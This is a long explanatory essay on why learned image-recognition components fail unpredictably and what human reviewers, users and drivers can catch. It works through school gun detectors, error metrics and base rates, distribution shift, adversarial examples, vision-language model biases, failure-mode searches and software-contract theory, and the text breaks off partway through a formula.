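# Human Oversight of Image Recognition Systems That Fail Unpredictably

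## What a learned vision component is and where people check it

Image recognition turns pictures into something a program can act on, such as the label "dog", the position of an object, or the characters on a number plate. Since the early 2010s, most of it has run on neural networks, very large formulas with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers gather images, people mark the right answer on each, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs mostly match those answers. Nobody writes rules for what a dog or a gun looks like. A learned vision component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from this kind of training.

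The training examples cover only a small fraction of the images the component will process in use, and engineers cannot tell where it will fail by inspecting the numbers adjusted in training. Products therefore rely on people to catch its errors. Someone confirms an alert before the police set out, ignores a caption that makes no sense, or takes back the steering wheel. Which errors these people can catch depends on the information they receive.

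### One frame from a school camera

Gun detection in schools is a convenient example because a person takes over from the software at a definite point. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, probably hundreds of American school buildings use some form of AI weapons detection, though hard data are scarce. One common type uses a school's existing security cameras. ROC (2026), a supplier, describes such a system as a series of stages, each of which can fail in its own way.

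The chain starts with a frame of video, a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. If the stream drops out, the picture quality is low, or the camera points the wrong way, the gun may be missing from those numbers, and no later stage can recover it. When a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, the detection software was running, but the supplier told Undark that the gun never came into view of a connected camera.

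Suppliers publish little about the next component, the network, so the clearest descriptions of how it works come from academic papers. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a weapon detector whose code has been released. For each frame, the network returns a list of rectangles around objects that may be weapons, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Guns are hard to detect in video because they fill very few pixels, hands and clothing hide parts of them, and other objects at odd angles look much like them (*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video*, 2025).

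Someone has to choose a threshold score above which the system treats a rectangle as a gun and below which it discards the rectangle. Dumitru and Spînu set theirs at 0.7 and also require the detection to persist over several frames before the system raises an alert. Omnilert, one of the main suppliers to schools, describes a similar routine in which its software finds a person, looks for a firearm near the body, and then follows the object from frame to frame to check that it moves as a held gun would.

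The system sends any remaining detection to a person as an alert. Omnilert says that in most systems the alert is one still image with a box drawn on it. Its own product adds a zoomed picture and a short clip from just before and after. The person sees nothing else. ZeroEyes, a competitor with its own review centre, told Undark that its reviewers' screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. A reviewer in this position can therefore stop a false alarm (an alert about something that is not there) but cannot catch a miss (a gun that the component failed to report), because a miss never appears on the screen.

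### Counting the errors

Before a component goes into use, its developers estimate how often it errs by testing it on images it was not trained on. Google's introductory *Datasets* describes the usual practice, which is to divide the images into a training set, a validation set for checking progress during development, and a test set for the final measurement. The test set should contain no duplicates of training images and should resemble what the component will meet in use. Each time developers adjust the component in response to a test result, the next result on the same images becomes a less reliable guide to how it will perform on new ones.

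Dumitru and Spînu used 14,336 images from two public collections, with 10,041 for training, 2,104 for validation and 2,191 for testing. They included pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards as examples of objects that are not weapons. Both collections came already divided, so the test images are new to the network but come from the same two sources as the training images. This is normal practice, but it means the test cannot show how the detector would perform on images unlike any in either collection, such as those from a dim corridor camera.

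Each image has four possible outcomes. The invented counts below are for a gun detector tested on 10,000 images, 100 of which show a gun, at two threshold settings.

| Outcome | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun present, alert | 90 | 60 |
| Gun present, no alert (miss) | 10 | 40 |
| No gun, alert (false alarm) | 198 | 20 |
| No gun, no alert | 9,702 | 9,880 |

Four measures come out of these counts, and Google gives the standard formulas. Take the column for 0.5:

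- Accuracy is the share of all images that the component got right: (90 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 97.9%.
- Recall is the share of real guns that it reported: 90 / 100, or 90%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of gun-free images that set off an alert: 198 / 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: 90 / 288, or 31%.

Accuracy, the figure advertisements often quote, is close to worthless for rare targets. A component that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate on these images, better than the detector at a threshold of 0.5, and would miss every gun. Precision matters most to the reviewer because it is the share of alerts that are correct. Here about seven in ten alerts are wrong.

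Raising the threshold to 0.9 lifts precision to 75% and cuts false alarms from 198 to 20, but the system misses 30 more guns. Accuracy still rises to 99.4%, so anyone who read only that figure would think the system had simply improved.

The trade-off between missed targets and false alarms is smaller when the scores separate targets from non-targets more clearly. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses toy data to show that when nearly all the targets score higher than everything else, a well-placed threshold produces almost no errors. Dumitru and Spînu found something similar with their face recogniser. After they loosened its threshold, it identified about 97% of the people it was supposed to know, up from 83%, and still accepted no strangers in their test photographs.

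Fire and smoke were another matter. On 4,306 still images the same researchers' detector found 89.7% of the fires and smoke plumes and gave a false alarm on 19.4% of the harmless pictures. With extra filters for confidence, size and colour, false alarms fell to 8.9% and detection fell to 53.6%. In counts, the filters removed about 210 false alarms and added about 830 misses. (The colour filter did most of the rejecting, so this is a stricter rule in general and not purely a higher threshold.)

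Using more evidence can ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections, which a stricter cut-off cannot do. When the system waited for a detection to persist over consecutive video frames, false alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, while detections fell only from 24 of 24 fire clips to 23. This is encouraging, and is probably why gun detectors also use several frames. But the test was small. One false alarm in 25 clips is compatible with a true rate as high as 20%, and a school camera runs all day, so it has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

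The measures also differ in how well they travel. Recall and the false alarm rate describe how the component treats each kind of image. Precision depends in addition on how common the target is. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the false alarm rate and $p$ the share of images that show a gun, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The same invented detector at 0.5 ($r = 0.9$, $f = 0.02$) has a precision of 99% if four images in five show a gun and 31% if one in a hundred does. If one in a million does, about one alert in 22,000 is correct. Dumitru and Spînu report 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall for their weapon detector, on a test set in which roughly four images in five contain a weapon. The recall might carry over to similar images elsewhere, but the precision would drop in a school, where almost no frame contains a gun. The Baltimore Banner reports that in Baltimore County,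 Maryland, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 needed a police response.

### Classifiers, detectors and models that answer in text

The weapon component above is an object detector, which returns positions as well as labels. A classifier gives only one label to a whole image or clip, chosen from a fixed list. Dumitru and Spînu's system also contains a classifier, which sorts short clips into normal behaviour, fighting and vandalism, with 94.33% accuracy on its validation clips. It has only these three labels, so it will give one of them even to a clip of someone collapsing from illness.

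In 2026 the detector is the standard tool for live cameras, and much of the field uses one family of detectors, YOLO ("you only look once"). Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, call it the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for the company that makes it, but *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the version released in January, also describes that company as the leading force in the field. Speed explains much of YOLO's wide use. The new version processes an image in 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor. The same package also includes classifiers. Older versions remain in use, and Dumitru and Spînu built their weapon detector on one of them, YOLOv8.

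Like classifiers, ordinary detectors are limited to the categories they were trained on. *YOLOE-26* (2026) describes a variant that lets an operator type the name of an object and get back boxes around anything that matches. This is useful for buyers but makes the detector harder to test, because a test set measures errors only for the prompts it includes, and operators can type others.

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in text, for example with a description, a reading of a form, or an opinion on whether a plant looks diseased. The general chat assistants of 2026 work this way, and they are where most people knowingly use image recognition. School gun detection mostly doesn't use these models, and Omnilert tells customers that its product is not a language model. The errors discussed on the previous pages are harder to count in free text. A reply can get nine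 details right and one wrong, and it usually comes without a score to set a threshold on, so someone has to decide what counts as a false alarm or a miss before counting them.

### Where people stand

People check these components from three positions. In each one, the person needs enough time, a view of the evidence, and the authority to stop what happens next. The positions differ mainly in which of these the person has too little of.

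A reviewer checks an output before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may work for the supplier, the customer or an outside monitoring firm, as Omnilert explains. ZeroEyes (2026) advertises alerts to police and schools as quickly as 3 to 5 seconds after detection, including the human check, which leaves the reviewer a few seconds at most to look at the picture. Intel, describing ZeroEyes' product, says that it processes more than three billion images a day and that a person reviews every detection. Both figures are promotional, but if the image count is roughly right, a component that raised a false alarm on one image in a million would still send reviewers some 3,000 false alerts a day. Reviewers judge from what the alert contains, which can mislead them as well as the software. According to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, ZeroEyes' own reviewers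 apparently let through an alert about a clarinet.

A reviewer's authority to cancel an alert means little if other people can still act on it. In Baltimore County, trained safety staff either validate an alert, which brings the police, or cancel it, which is supposed to end the matter, according to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). But the district also sends alerts to other staff for their information, and in October 2025 a principal passed on an alert without noticing it had been cancelled, so the police came anyway.

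That principal was in practice a user, someone who receives an output and decides what to do with it. Most users face much lower stakes, such as when they search their photographs for "beach", point a phone at a foreign menu, or ask an assistant what a rash might be. They often have plenty of time, and nobody can overrule their decision about what to do next. But they may not be able to tell whether the output is correct. Someone searching for a beach can see at once that a picture shows a car park, but a traveller who can't read the menu can't tell a wrong translation from a right one.

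The driver of a car that partly steers itself has the least time to catch an error. The car acts on the component's output without waiting for anyone, so the driver has to notice the error while the car is already responding to it. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres each second, so it travels 90 metres if the driver hesitates for three seconds. The driver has full authority, through the brake and the wheel. The driver can also see the road directly, and so can catch a miss where a gun reviewer cannot. But the driver generally has to infer from the car's behaviour that the component has overlooked something, and has to keep watching through long stretches when it has overlooked nothing. Dumitru and Spînu cite research on camera operators whose attention dropped markedly after a fairly short spell of continuous watching. They use it to argue for automating surveillance, but it applies at least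 as strongly to a driver whom automation has left with nothing to do except watch.

In all three positions, the person compensates for errors that the makers could not rule out. The makers can offer test results, but these describe performance on a particular set of images. *Two big challenges in machine learning* (Bottou, 2015) calls the resulting guarantee a weak contract because it lapses once the images change. If nobody can list a component's failures in advance, it is unclear what its makers can promise and which errors are left for people to catch.

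## Why image recognition fails in ways that are hard to predict

Training adjusts a network to match the labels on its images, regardless of which features produce the match. If nearly every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, green ground predicts the label "cow" about as well as the animal's outline does, and nothing in the training procedure favours the outline. The people who gathered the photographs may never have noticed the grass. Many failures occur because a network learns to rely on something that accompanied the right answer in training, then processes an image that has one without the other.

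### Background and texture

For several years, the best-known example was networks' reliance on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes tests on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, the figure was about 22%. A network trained on a different collection of photographs also favored texture, as did very deep, very wide and very compact networks, so the cause was not a single design.

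Part of the models' preference for texture over shape came from how engineers prepared the training images. Engineers often alter each picture to add variety. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), adding colour distortion, noise and blur substantially reduced the preference for texture, while random cropping increased it, presumably because a crop may keep an animal's fur but lose its outline.

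*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the original finding that these networks favour texture over shape. Its tests suppress one cue at a time and measure how far accuracy falls, and by that measure the networks depend mainly on local shapes. Both results could be right, since a network may rely on texture when texture and shape conflict but still depend on shapes in ordinary photographs. But seven years after the first result, researchers still disagreed about which features determine the outputs of some of the most studied networks. A supplier is unlikely to have a better account of its own component, which has been studied much less.

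The background of an image can also mislead newer systems. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered one countable detail in pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fifth leg to a dog, and asked five leading vision-language models to count. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points, nearly doubling it. The background had been biasing the answers towards the usual number, even though it was irrelevant to the count.

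### Images unlike the training images

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a component processes in use and those its developers used for training and testing. It causes errors when it affects the features the component depends on. If the component used fine edges to tell one category from another in sharp photographs, fog or a cheaper lens removes those edges, and the component must still return a result.

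The classic measurement is in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which altered test photographs in 15 ways, including fog, snow, motion blur and sensor noise, each at five strengths. ResNet-50 labels about 76% of the clean photographs correctly and about 39% of the altered ones. Scores have risen a great deal since then because engineers now train on far larger collections of images and add similar distortions to them. This helps with the distortions they thought to include, but not necessarily with others.

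More recent systems still have this problem. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) summarises several results from 2025. Vision-language models rarely flagged artificially degraded medical images as poor, even when asked about quality, and gave inaccurate diagnoses. On degraded charts, models gave wrong answers with high confidence, which matters for any product that uses confidence to decide which images go to a person. Shifts that don't affect picture quality can also cause failures. Across 16 models, performance was good on Western objects and customs and poor on those from Asia and Africa.

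### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Ordinary test scores often don't show which components will withstand distribution shift, which makes it harder for developers to manage. Many different settings of a network's adjustable numbers fit the training images equally well, and the data don't determine which one training produces. Researchers call this underspecification.

For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random numbers it started from. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on some kinds of distorted photographs. Networks that grade eye photographs for diabetic damage also performed alike on the standard test but differed on images from a type of camera absent from training.

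*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to say how many legs are visible in a picture of a peacock. The model can locate the legs and count them, or it can recognise the peacock and return the number of legs that peacocks normally have. Both methods give the same answer for every ordinary peacock, so no test made only of ordinary peacocks, however large, can show which one the model is using.

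Buyers who compare products only by their average scores can miss differences between them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models on 522 questions about photographs and videos. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 finished two points apart overall, but GPT-6.1 Sol was 11 points ahead on the video questions and 6 points behind on the still images. This gap has more than one possible explanation, because the models are different products and not copies of one network.

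### Small changes made on purpose

An attacker can make an image recognition component fail far more effectively than bad weather can. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the example of a network that labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Each change has a tiny effect on the output, but a photograph has many pixels, and the effects add up when someone chooses all the changes to push the output in the same direction.

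Engineers now include deliberately altered images in training. This protects against the kinds of alteration used in training, but it usually makes the system somewhat less accurate on normal pictures, and no general remedy exists. Human review helps only against attacks that cause false alarms, because reviewers never receive the images in which a detector has missed something.

### Answers that follow what is usually true

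Vision-language models also fail because of how developers build them. Developers generally start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and *CounterCount* (2026) explains that the associations in that text carry over to pictures. For example, dogs have four legs in nearly everything written about them.

Vo, Dang and colleagues tested how five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, handled altered pictures. All five identified and counted everything correctly in 66 unaltered pictures of animals, logos, flags and board games. The researchers then added a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, and asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. Average counting accuracy fell to 17% overall and 1% for birds with three legs.

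The wrong answers followed a pattern. The researchers had written down the usual answer to each question beforehand, and 76% of all the models' answers matched it. Writing the brand's name on an altered logo lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which suggests that text associations contributed to the errors. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models produced more reasoning text, then fell as they produced still more.

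The wording of a request can also change a model's answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives the example of a caption with its last word missing, about a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding up "to her". A small open model filled in "nose", which had a probability of 99.8% based on the words alone. With "in front of her" instead, that probability dropped to 15%, and the model answered "face" for the same picture. This is one of ten cases chosen to illustrate the effect, so it can't be used to estimate how common the effect is.

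It is natural to conclude that the models cannot count legs. Wang and colleagues found a way to test that. They describe the probability of an answer $A$ as a sum over the different procedures $s$ that could produce it:

$$p(A \mid I, Q, D) = \sum_{s} p(A \mid I, Q, s)\; p(s \mid I, Q, D)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $Q$ is the question and $D$ is a set of worked examples placed in the prompt. The first factor describes what a procedure would answer, and the second describes how much weight that procedure gets. Worked examples don't change the model's parameters, so they mainly affect the second factor. If a model can count but gives most of the weight to recalling the typical number of legs, examples of other animals with unusual numbers of legs should correct it. The examples should help little if the model cannot count.

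The largest model tested was Qwen3-VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters. With 16 examples, it gained 27 points on altered pictures and only 3 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, both scores would have risen about equally. So large models often had the ability to use the image, but the usual answer overrode it. Small models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures. A version with 8 billion parameters got 11.5 points worse on pictures of objects facing unusual directions.

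Giving the examples to a version with 32 billion parameters lowered its counting score on ordinary pictures by 7 points. More importantly, whoever chooses the examples has to know what kind of surprise is coming. A researcher who has just drawn the extra leg knows this, but someone photographing an unfamiliar pill or a misprinted form doesn't.

Newer models also do worse on altered images. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5, released in August 2025, answered 78.3% of questions correctly on original images and 46.7% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The questions differ from those of Vo, Dang and colleagues, so comparing these figures with the 17% would not show how much models have improved. Showing a model the original image next to the altered one helped in many cases, but only partly.

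The best evidence on the models of autumn 2026 comes from a test by Guo and colleagues, with questions about things a picture implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September, scored 53.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41.6%. When asked whether a diver could see a particular black fish, Astra answered that the line of sight was clear, but the fish was behind the diver.

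These scores measure something other than a tendency to give the usual answer. When the researchers withheld the pictures, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so the rest of its correct answers depended on seeing them. The researchers also rejected any question that a close look at one part of the picture would settle. That excludes plain leg counting, so the scores are not evidence that Astra still miscounts the legs of three-legged peacocks. They do show that the strongest current models make many errors on pictures that most adults read correctly at a glance.

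### A concept missing from the paired data

An account from October 2026 concerns an earlier stage in the process. Many vision-language models join a network trained on pictures to a language model through a connecting part, which turns the network's output into something the language model can process. Engineers train this part on pictures paired with text, but it doesn't necessarily work for everything that the network and the language model can each handle separately.

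Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They removed several everyday concepts, including pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from the paired image-text data. The vision half was a network that had learned to classify photographs of these objects without ever processing text, and the language half could already write about them.

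On roughly 100 pictures per concept, the finished model named the object 21.5% of the time. With the paired data left complete, it did so 87.3% of the time. In much smaller models the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. The model described one pizza as a large round pie with a crust and one umbrella as a colourful kite. The scoring required the actual word, so the pie description counted as a failure, though a person would find it passable. The kite description is plainly wrong, and a blind user relying on it would have no way to know.

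The explanation involves how each half stores concepts. Inside a network, a concept corresponds to a list of numbers, called a vector. Write $v_i$ for the vector of concept $i$ in the vision half and $w_i$ for its vector in the language half. The simplest connection is a linear map, which multiplies and adds these numbers in a fixed way. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map taking every $v_i$ to its $w_i$ exists exactly when

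$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_i a_i w_i = 0 \quad \text{for every choice of numbers } a_i.$$

Any relation among concepts in the vision half must also hold in the language half. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in both halves, a connection trained on horses and stripes will correctly map its first zebra from vision to language, but if the relation holds in only one half, the connection will map the zebra to the wrong place in the language half.

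Relations between concepts that hold in language models often fail to hold in vision models. One study tested both on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The right concept was among the ten nearest more than 75% of the time in the language models, and less than 45% of the time in the vision models. A vision network can also represent two photographs almost identically when their captions have little in common. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the data, because a photograph and its caption contain different information, and they expect it to persist in larger models.

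That conclusion is probably too broad if read as a limit on what larger models can do. The same 7-billion-parameter design could name the objects once the paired data included them. The mismatch limits how far the connection generalises to concepts without pairs, and a model trained on more pairs will have fewer such gaps. The researchers also compared 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision halves. The versions whose two halves matched better made fewer errors on four tests of simple visual failures, including the altered pictures of Vo, Dang and colleagues. This is a correlation, and the researchers say they have not shown that repairing the mismatch reduces the errors.

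Even on the narrower reading, the result is a problem for testing. If a developer tested the vision and language halves separately on pizzas, both would pass. The failure appears only when the halves are combined, and a developer would find it only by thinking to test a concept missing from the paired data.

### Searching for failures

Developers cannot work out the failures from the training data, so they search for failure modes, which are describable kinds of input on which the component errs much more often than its average. A reviewer can watch for a failure mode such as "often wrong about which way people are facing", but not for an average such as "wrong on 3% of images".

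One method is to sort the errors from a test by possible cause. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models, using eleven possible causes. On questions about whether something would fit or was physically feasible, 62% of the failures came from misjudging size or distance. On questions about what would happen next, 42% came from misreading which way something was facing. This is useful, but it only covers errors on images that somebody already chose to test.

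*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond an existing set of questions by training a model to write new, hard ones. This questioner writes questions about a photograph, the model being tested answers them, and a third model judges whether each question was fair and each answer correct. The questioner earns a reward for a fair question that gets a wrong answer, with a larger reward if the question differs from its earlier successes, and it incurs a penalty for unfair questions. Over many rounds, training makes the questioner more likely to write the kinds of question that earn rewards.

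The researchers used 1,000 photographs and small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Training the questioner raised the share of its valid questions that were answered wrongly from 32.2% to 47.6%. To group the thousands of questions, the researchers had a model list the skills each one required, then clustered similar skills by computer and named each cluster. The trained questioner covered 126 skills, compared with 109 for the untrained one. Eleven skills appeared only after training. One of these was spotting damage to an object, and about half the answers to those questions were wrong.

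The same results show why this kind of search cannot establish that it has found every failure. The trained questioners missed six skills that simpler methods had found, including matching a caption to a picture, which the examined model got wrong 37% of the time. When the researchers asked for four questions per photograph instead of two, the number of skills rose from 126 to 137, so the search was still finding new ones. A larger questioner made the strongest of the examined models fail on 39% of questions, while a smaller one made the same model fail on 29%. The researchers also left out any skill with 20 or fewer questions, which is a sensible way to reduce noise but removes rare failures from the list.

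The percentages also depend on what the search rewards. Without the reward for variety, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, mostly because the questioner kept reusing a few successful question forms such as "How many". These figures are not estimates of how often a user would get a wrong answer. The judging is also imperfect, since people agreed with the automatic evaluator about whether an answer was wrong in only 75% of the cases they checked.

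Random sampling can also miss rare failures. If a failure affects a share $p$ of images, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. After 10,000 images without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.03%. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 864,000 a day, so the component might fail on about 260 of them. This estimate holds only if the 10,000 images came from the same kind of scene as the camera's frames.

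### Errors that different models share

An obvious response is to have a second model check the first. This works well if their errors are unrelated. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of images. With unrelated errors, both are wrong on 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. But the general formula is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}),$$

and if the second model is wrong on 60% of the images that defeat the first, both are wrong on 3%. The check would then catch two errors in five instead of nineteen in twenty.

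The failure analysis by Guo and colleagues suggests that real models are closer to the bad case. At least five of the 24 models failed on 503 of the 522 questions. For the median question among these 503, 80% of the failing models failed for that question's most common cause. The cause was strongly related to the type of question and hardly at all to which model was answering, even though the models came from eight companies.

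The 80% figure warrants some caution. One model, Claude Opus 5, assigned all the labels, using the question, the reference answer and the wrong answer. Some of the agreement comes from the questions themselves, since a question about whether a sofa fits through a door will mostly produce errors about size. Two models can also fail for the same reason but give different wrong answers, and comparing those answers would still reveal a problem.

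The figure also does not show how often one model fails when another has failed, which is the probability a checker needs. The totals suggest that questions that are easy or hard for one model tend to be so for the others. On average, about 16 of the 24 models failed each question. If the failures had been distributed at random, questions that fewer than five models failed would be extremely rare, but there were 19.

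When two models disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so it makes sense for the operator to send the image to a person. Agreement is only weak evidence that the models are right, because both may have made the same mistake. A product that presents agreement as confirmation would give its reviewers false confidence.

A check is more useful if it adds new information. When Guo and colleagues let several models use software tools to crop, enlarge and re-examine the pictures, total failures fell from 944 to 759. But errors in which a model assumed that two things overlapping in the picture were also next to each other in depth only fell from 102 to 101. Enlarging a photograph reveals small details but cannot recover the distance between objects. A second camera at a different angle could, and would probably prevent more of these errors than a second model examining the same image. People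 are a promising check for a similar reason, since they answered 93.1% of the questions correctly and so must have succeeded on many that nearly every model failed. However, they did not have to answer within seconds.

### What can be predicted

A sceptic might argue that these failures are now fairly predictable. Vo, Dang and colleagues wrote down most of the wrong answers in advance, and Gideoni and colleagues knew which objects their model would struggle to name. On this view, the failures may seem unpredictable only because they have not been studied enough, and suppliers could fix that with more effort.

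The objection is right that known kinds of failure can be predicted. Altered familiar objects, unusual cameras, overlapping objects and concepts without paired examples will all cause errors, and a supplier has no excuse for not testing for them. But someone first had to think of each kind, and the searches described above were still finding new ones when they ended.

Predicting how often a component will fail is harder. Its overall error rate in use is $\sum_k q_k e_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of images of kind $k$ and $e_k$ is the error rate on that kind. For example, a hypothetical component might be wrong on 1% of ordinary frames and 40% of frames from rainy nights. If rainy nights make up 1% of the test images, the error rate in testing is 1.4%. If they make up 20% of the footage from a wet winter, the error rate in use is 8.8%. To predict that rate, the supplier needs $e_k$ from testing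 and $q_k$ from the customer's site, and the prediction will still leave out errors on any kind of image that nobody has identified.

The error rates for each kind also change when a supplier replaces the model. Jain and colleagues tested three models on questions from one trained method, and the percentages of wrong answers changed very unevenly from one model to the next.

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion |
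|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Matching patterns | 56.4% | 51.6% | 21.2% |
| Detecting fine differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |

The newest of the three models makes far fewer errors on fine differences but is no better than its predecessor at signs. Someone who had learned the old model's weaknesses would therefore know only part of what to look for in the new one.

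A reviewer or user needs to predict whether a particular output is wrong, which is the hardest prediction to make. They may know that a model misses most umbrellas and still not know whether it has missed this one. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to predict such errors from the internal states of four open models, before the models had produced any of their answer. They distinguished between failing to recognise the thing in the picture and recognising it but getting the fact wrong. In one of their examples, a model mistook a palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing. In another, the model recognised a moth but gave the wrong region for its habitat.

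To sort the errors, the researchers asked each model to confirm the right name for the thing in an image and reject three wrong ones, then repeated failed questions with the name supplied. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal numbers to predict the outcome. These numbers were useful for predicting recognition, but only weakly predicted whether a model that had recognised the thing would answer correctly once given its name. In a proof of concept, the researchers used the predictions to choose a remedy for each case, such as repairing the image or supplying facts, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points.

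This is progress on single errors, though under favourable conditions. The researchers needed access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of a closed product do not have. They made the poor-quality images themselves, by degrading pictures the model had recognised until it no longer did. Most importantly, they trained the classifiers on failures they had already found and labelled. No labelled examples exist for a kind of failure that nobody has found yet, so the classifier may give no warning of it.

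## What a software contract promises and what a trained recogniser can promise

Programmers who build a learned vision component into a product usually know little about its training, and just as little about most of the other software they use. They can manage with ordinary software because each part comes with a contract, a guarantee about its output for every input that meets stated conditions. In his 2015 talk, Bottou, then a researcher at Facebook, argued that trained components tend to disrupt this arrangement, an effect he called "annoying and often very costly".

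### Building on parts without reading them

Bottou notes that a car has about 30,000 parts and an aeroplane about 3 million. Nobody can keep so many details in mind, so an engineer picks a standard screw by its stated size and strength without thinking about the alloy. Sometimes the stated properties aren't enough. An engine's cooling assembly, for example, may store heat in such a complicated way that someone has to look inside. Engineers call this a leaking abstraction, and Bottou argues that leaks limit the complexity of what people can build.

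Software leaks less because a program resembles a mathematical proof. A mathematician can use a theorem without rechecking its proof, and in theory a programmer can use a routine without reading its code. Bottou thinks this helps explain why programs have grown so large. Debian, a free operating system, has around 400 million lines of code.

Bottou's example is a routine that sorts lists. A clever programmer uses it in a way its author never imagined, and the new program works because the routine sorts any list. Another clever programmer finds an equally inventive use for a trained object recogniser, but the images no longer resemble those in the supplier's test, so the recogniser outputs nonsense and the program fails. Bottou adds that collecting new images and retraining may or may not fix the second program.

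He imagines a product called DeepVisotron, advertised as detecting 1,000 categories of object with less than 1% errors. A network normally gives the same picture the same answer, so trying again doesn't help, and its errors can be concentrated in a few kinds of image. A buyer might miss this and read the figure as a 1% chance of error on any picture. If all 1,000 categories are equally common in the test, a recogniser that gets every image of nine categories wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 0.9%, which fits the advertised claim.

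The figure also holds only for the supplier's own test set, which makes it a weak contract in Bottou's sense.

### Connectedness and mousiness

Programmers accept weak contracts because for many tasks nobody can offer better ones. Bottou explains this with a problem from *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's late-1960s book on an early kind of learning machine. The problem is to decide whether a drawn shape is in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved that machines that combine evidence from small groups of points cannot do this, although a simple ordinary program can.

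The program is possible because connectedness has a mathematical definition. A set of black pixels is connected if a path of neighbouring black pixels joins any two of them. The procedure follows almost directly from this definition. The program marks one black pixel, then its black neighbours, then theirs, and continues until it finds no more to mark. If any black pixel remains unmarked, the shape is in more than one piece. A programmer can prove that this gives the right answer for every possible drawing, because the procedure marks exactly those pixels that a path can reach from the first one.

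People find it hard to judge whether a tangled drawing is connected, but they see at once which of two shapes is a mouse and which is a piece of cheese. Bottou calls the relevant property "mousiness", and it has no mathematical definition. A programmer can write rough rules about ears and tails, or collect labelled pictures and train a network. Either way, the program cannot be proved correct, because there is no exact statement of what it should do. The missing definition is also the reason for using learning. Sculley, Holt and colleagues wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that engineers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary program logic.

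Some tools can, however, prove properties of a single network over a bounded range of inputs, as Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) note in *SETA*. Such a proof might establish that a label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount, but it would not establish whether the label was right.

The only standard for judging a recogniser's label is what people would call the thing in the picture. This is an argument for human oversight that doesn't depend on people being more accurate. A reviewer can recognise a mouse without a definition of one, so they can judge a single output that no program could check against a specification.

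### The two promises as formulas

The sorting routine's promise has the form

$$\text{for every } x:\quad A(x) \Rightarrow G(x, f(x)),$$

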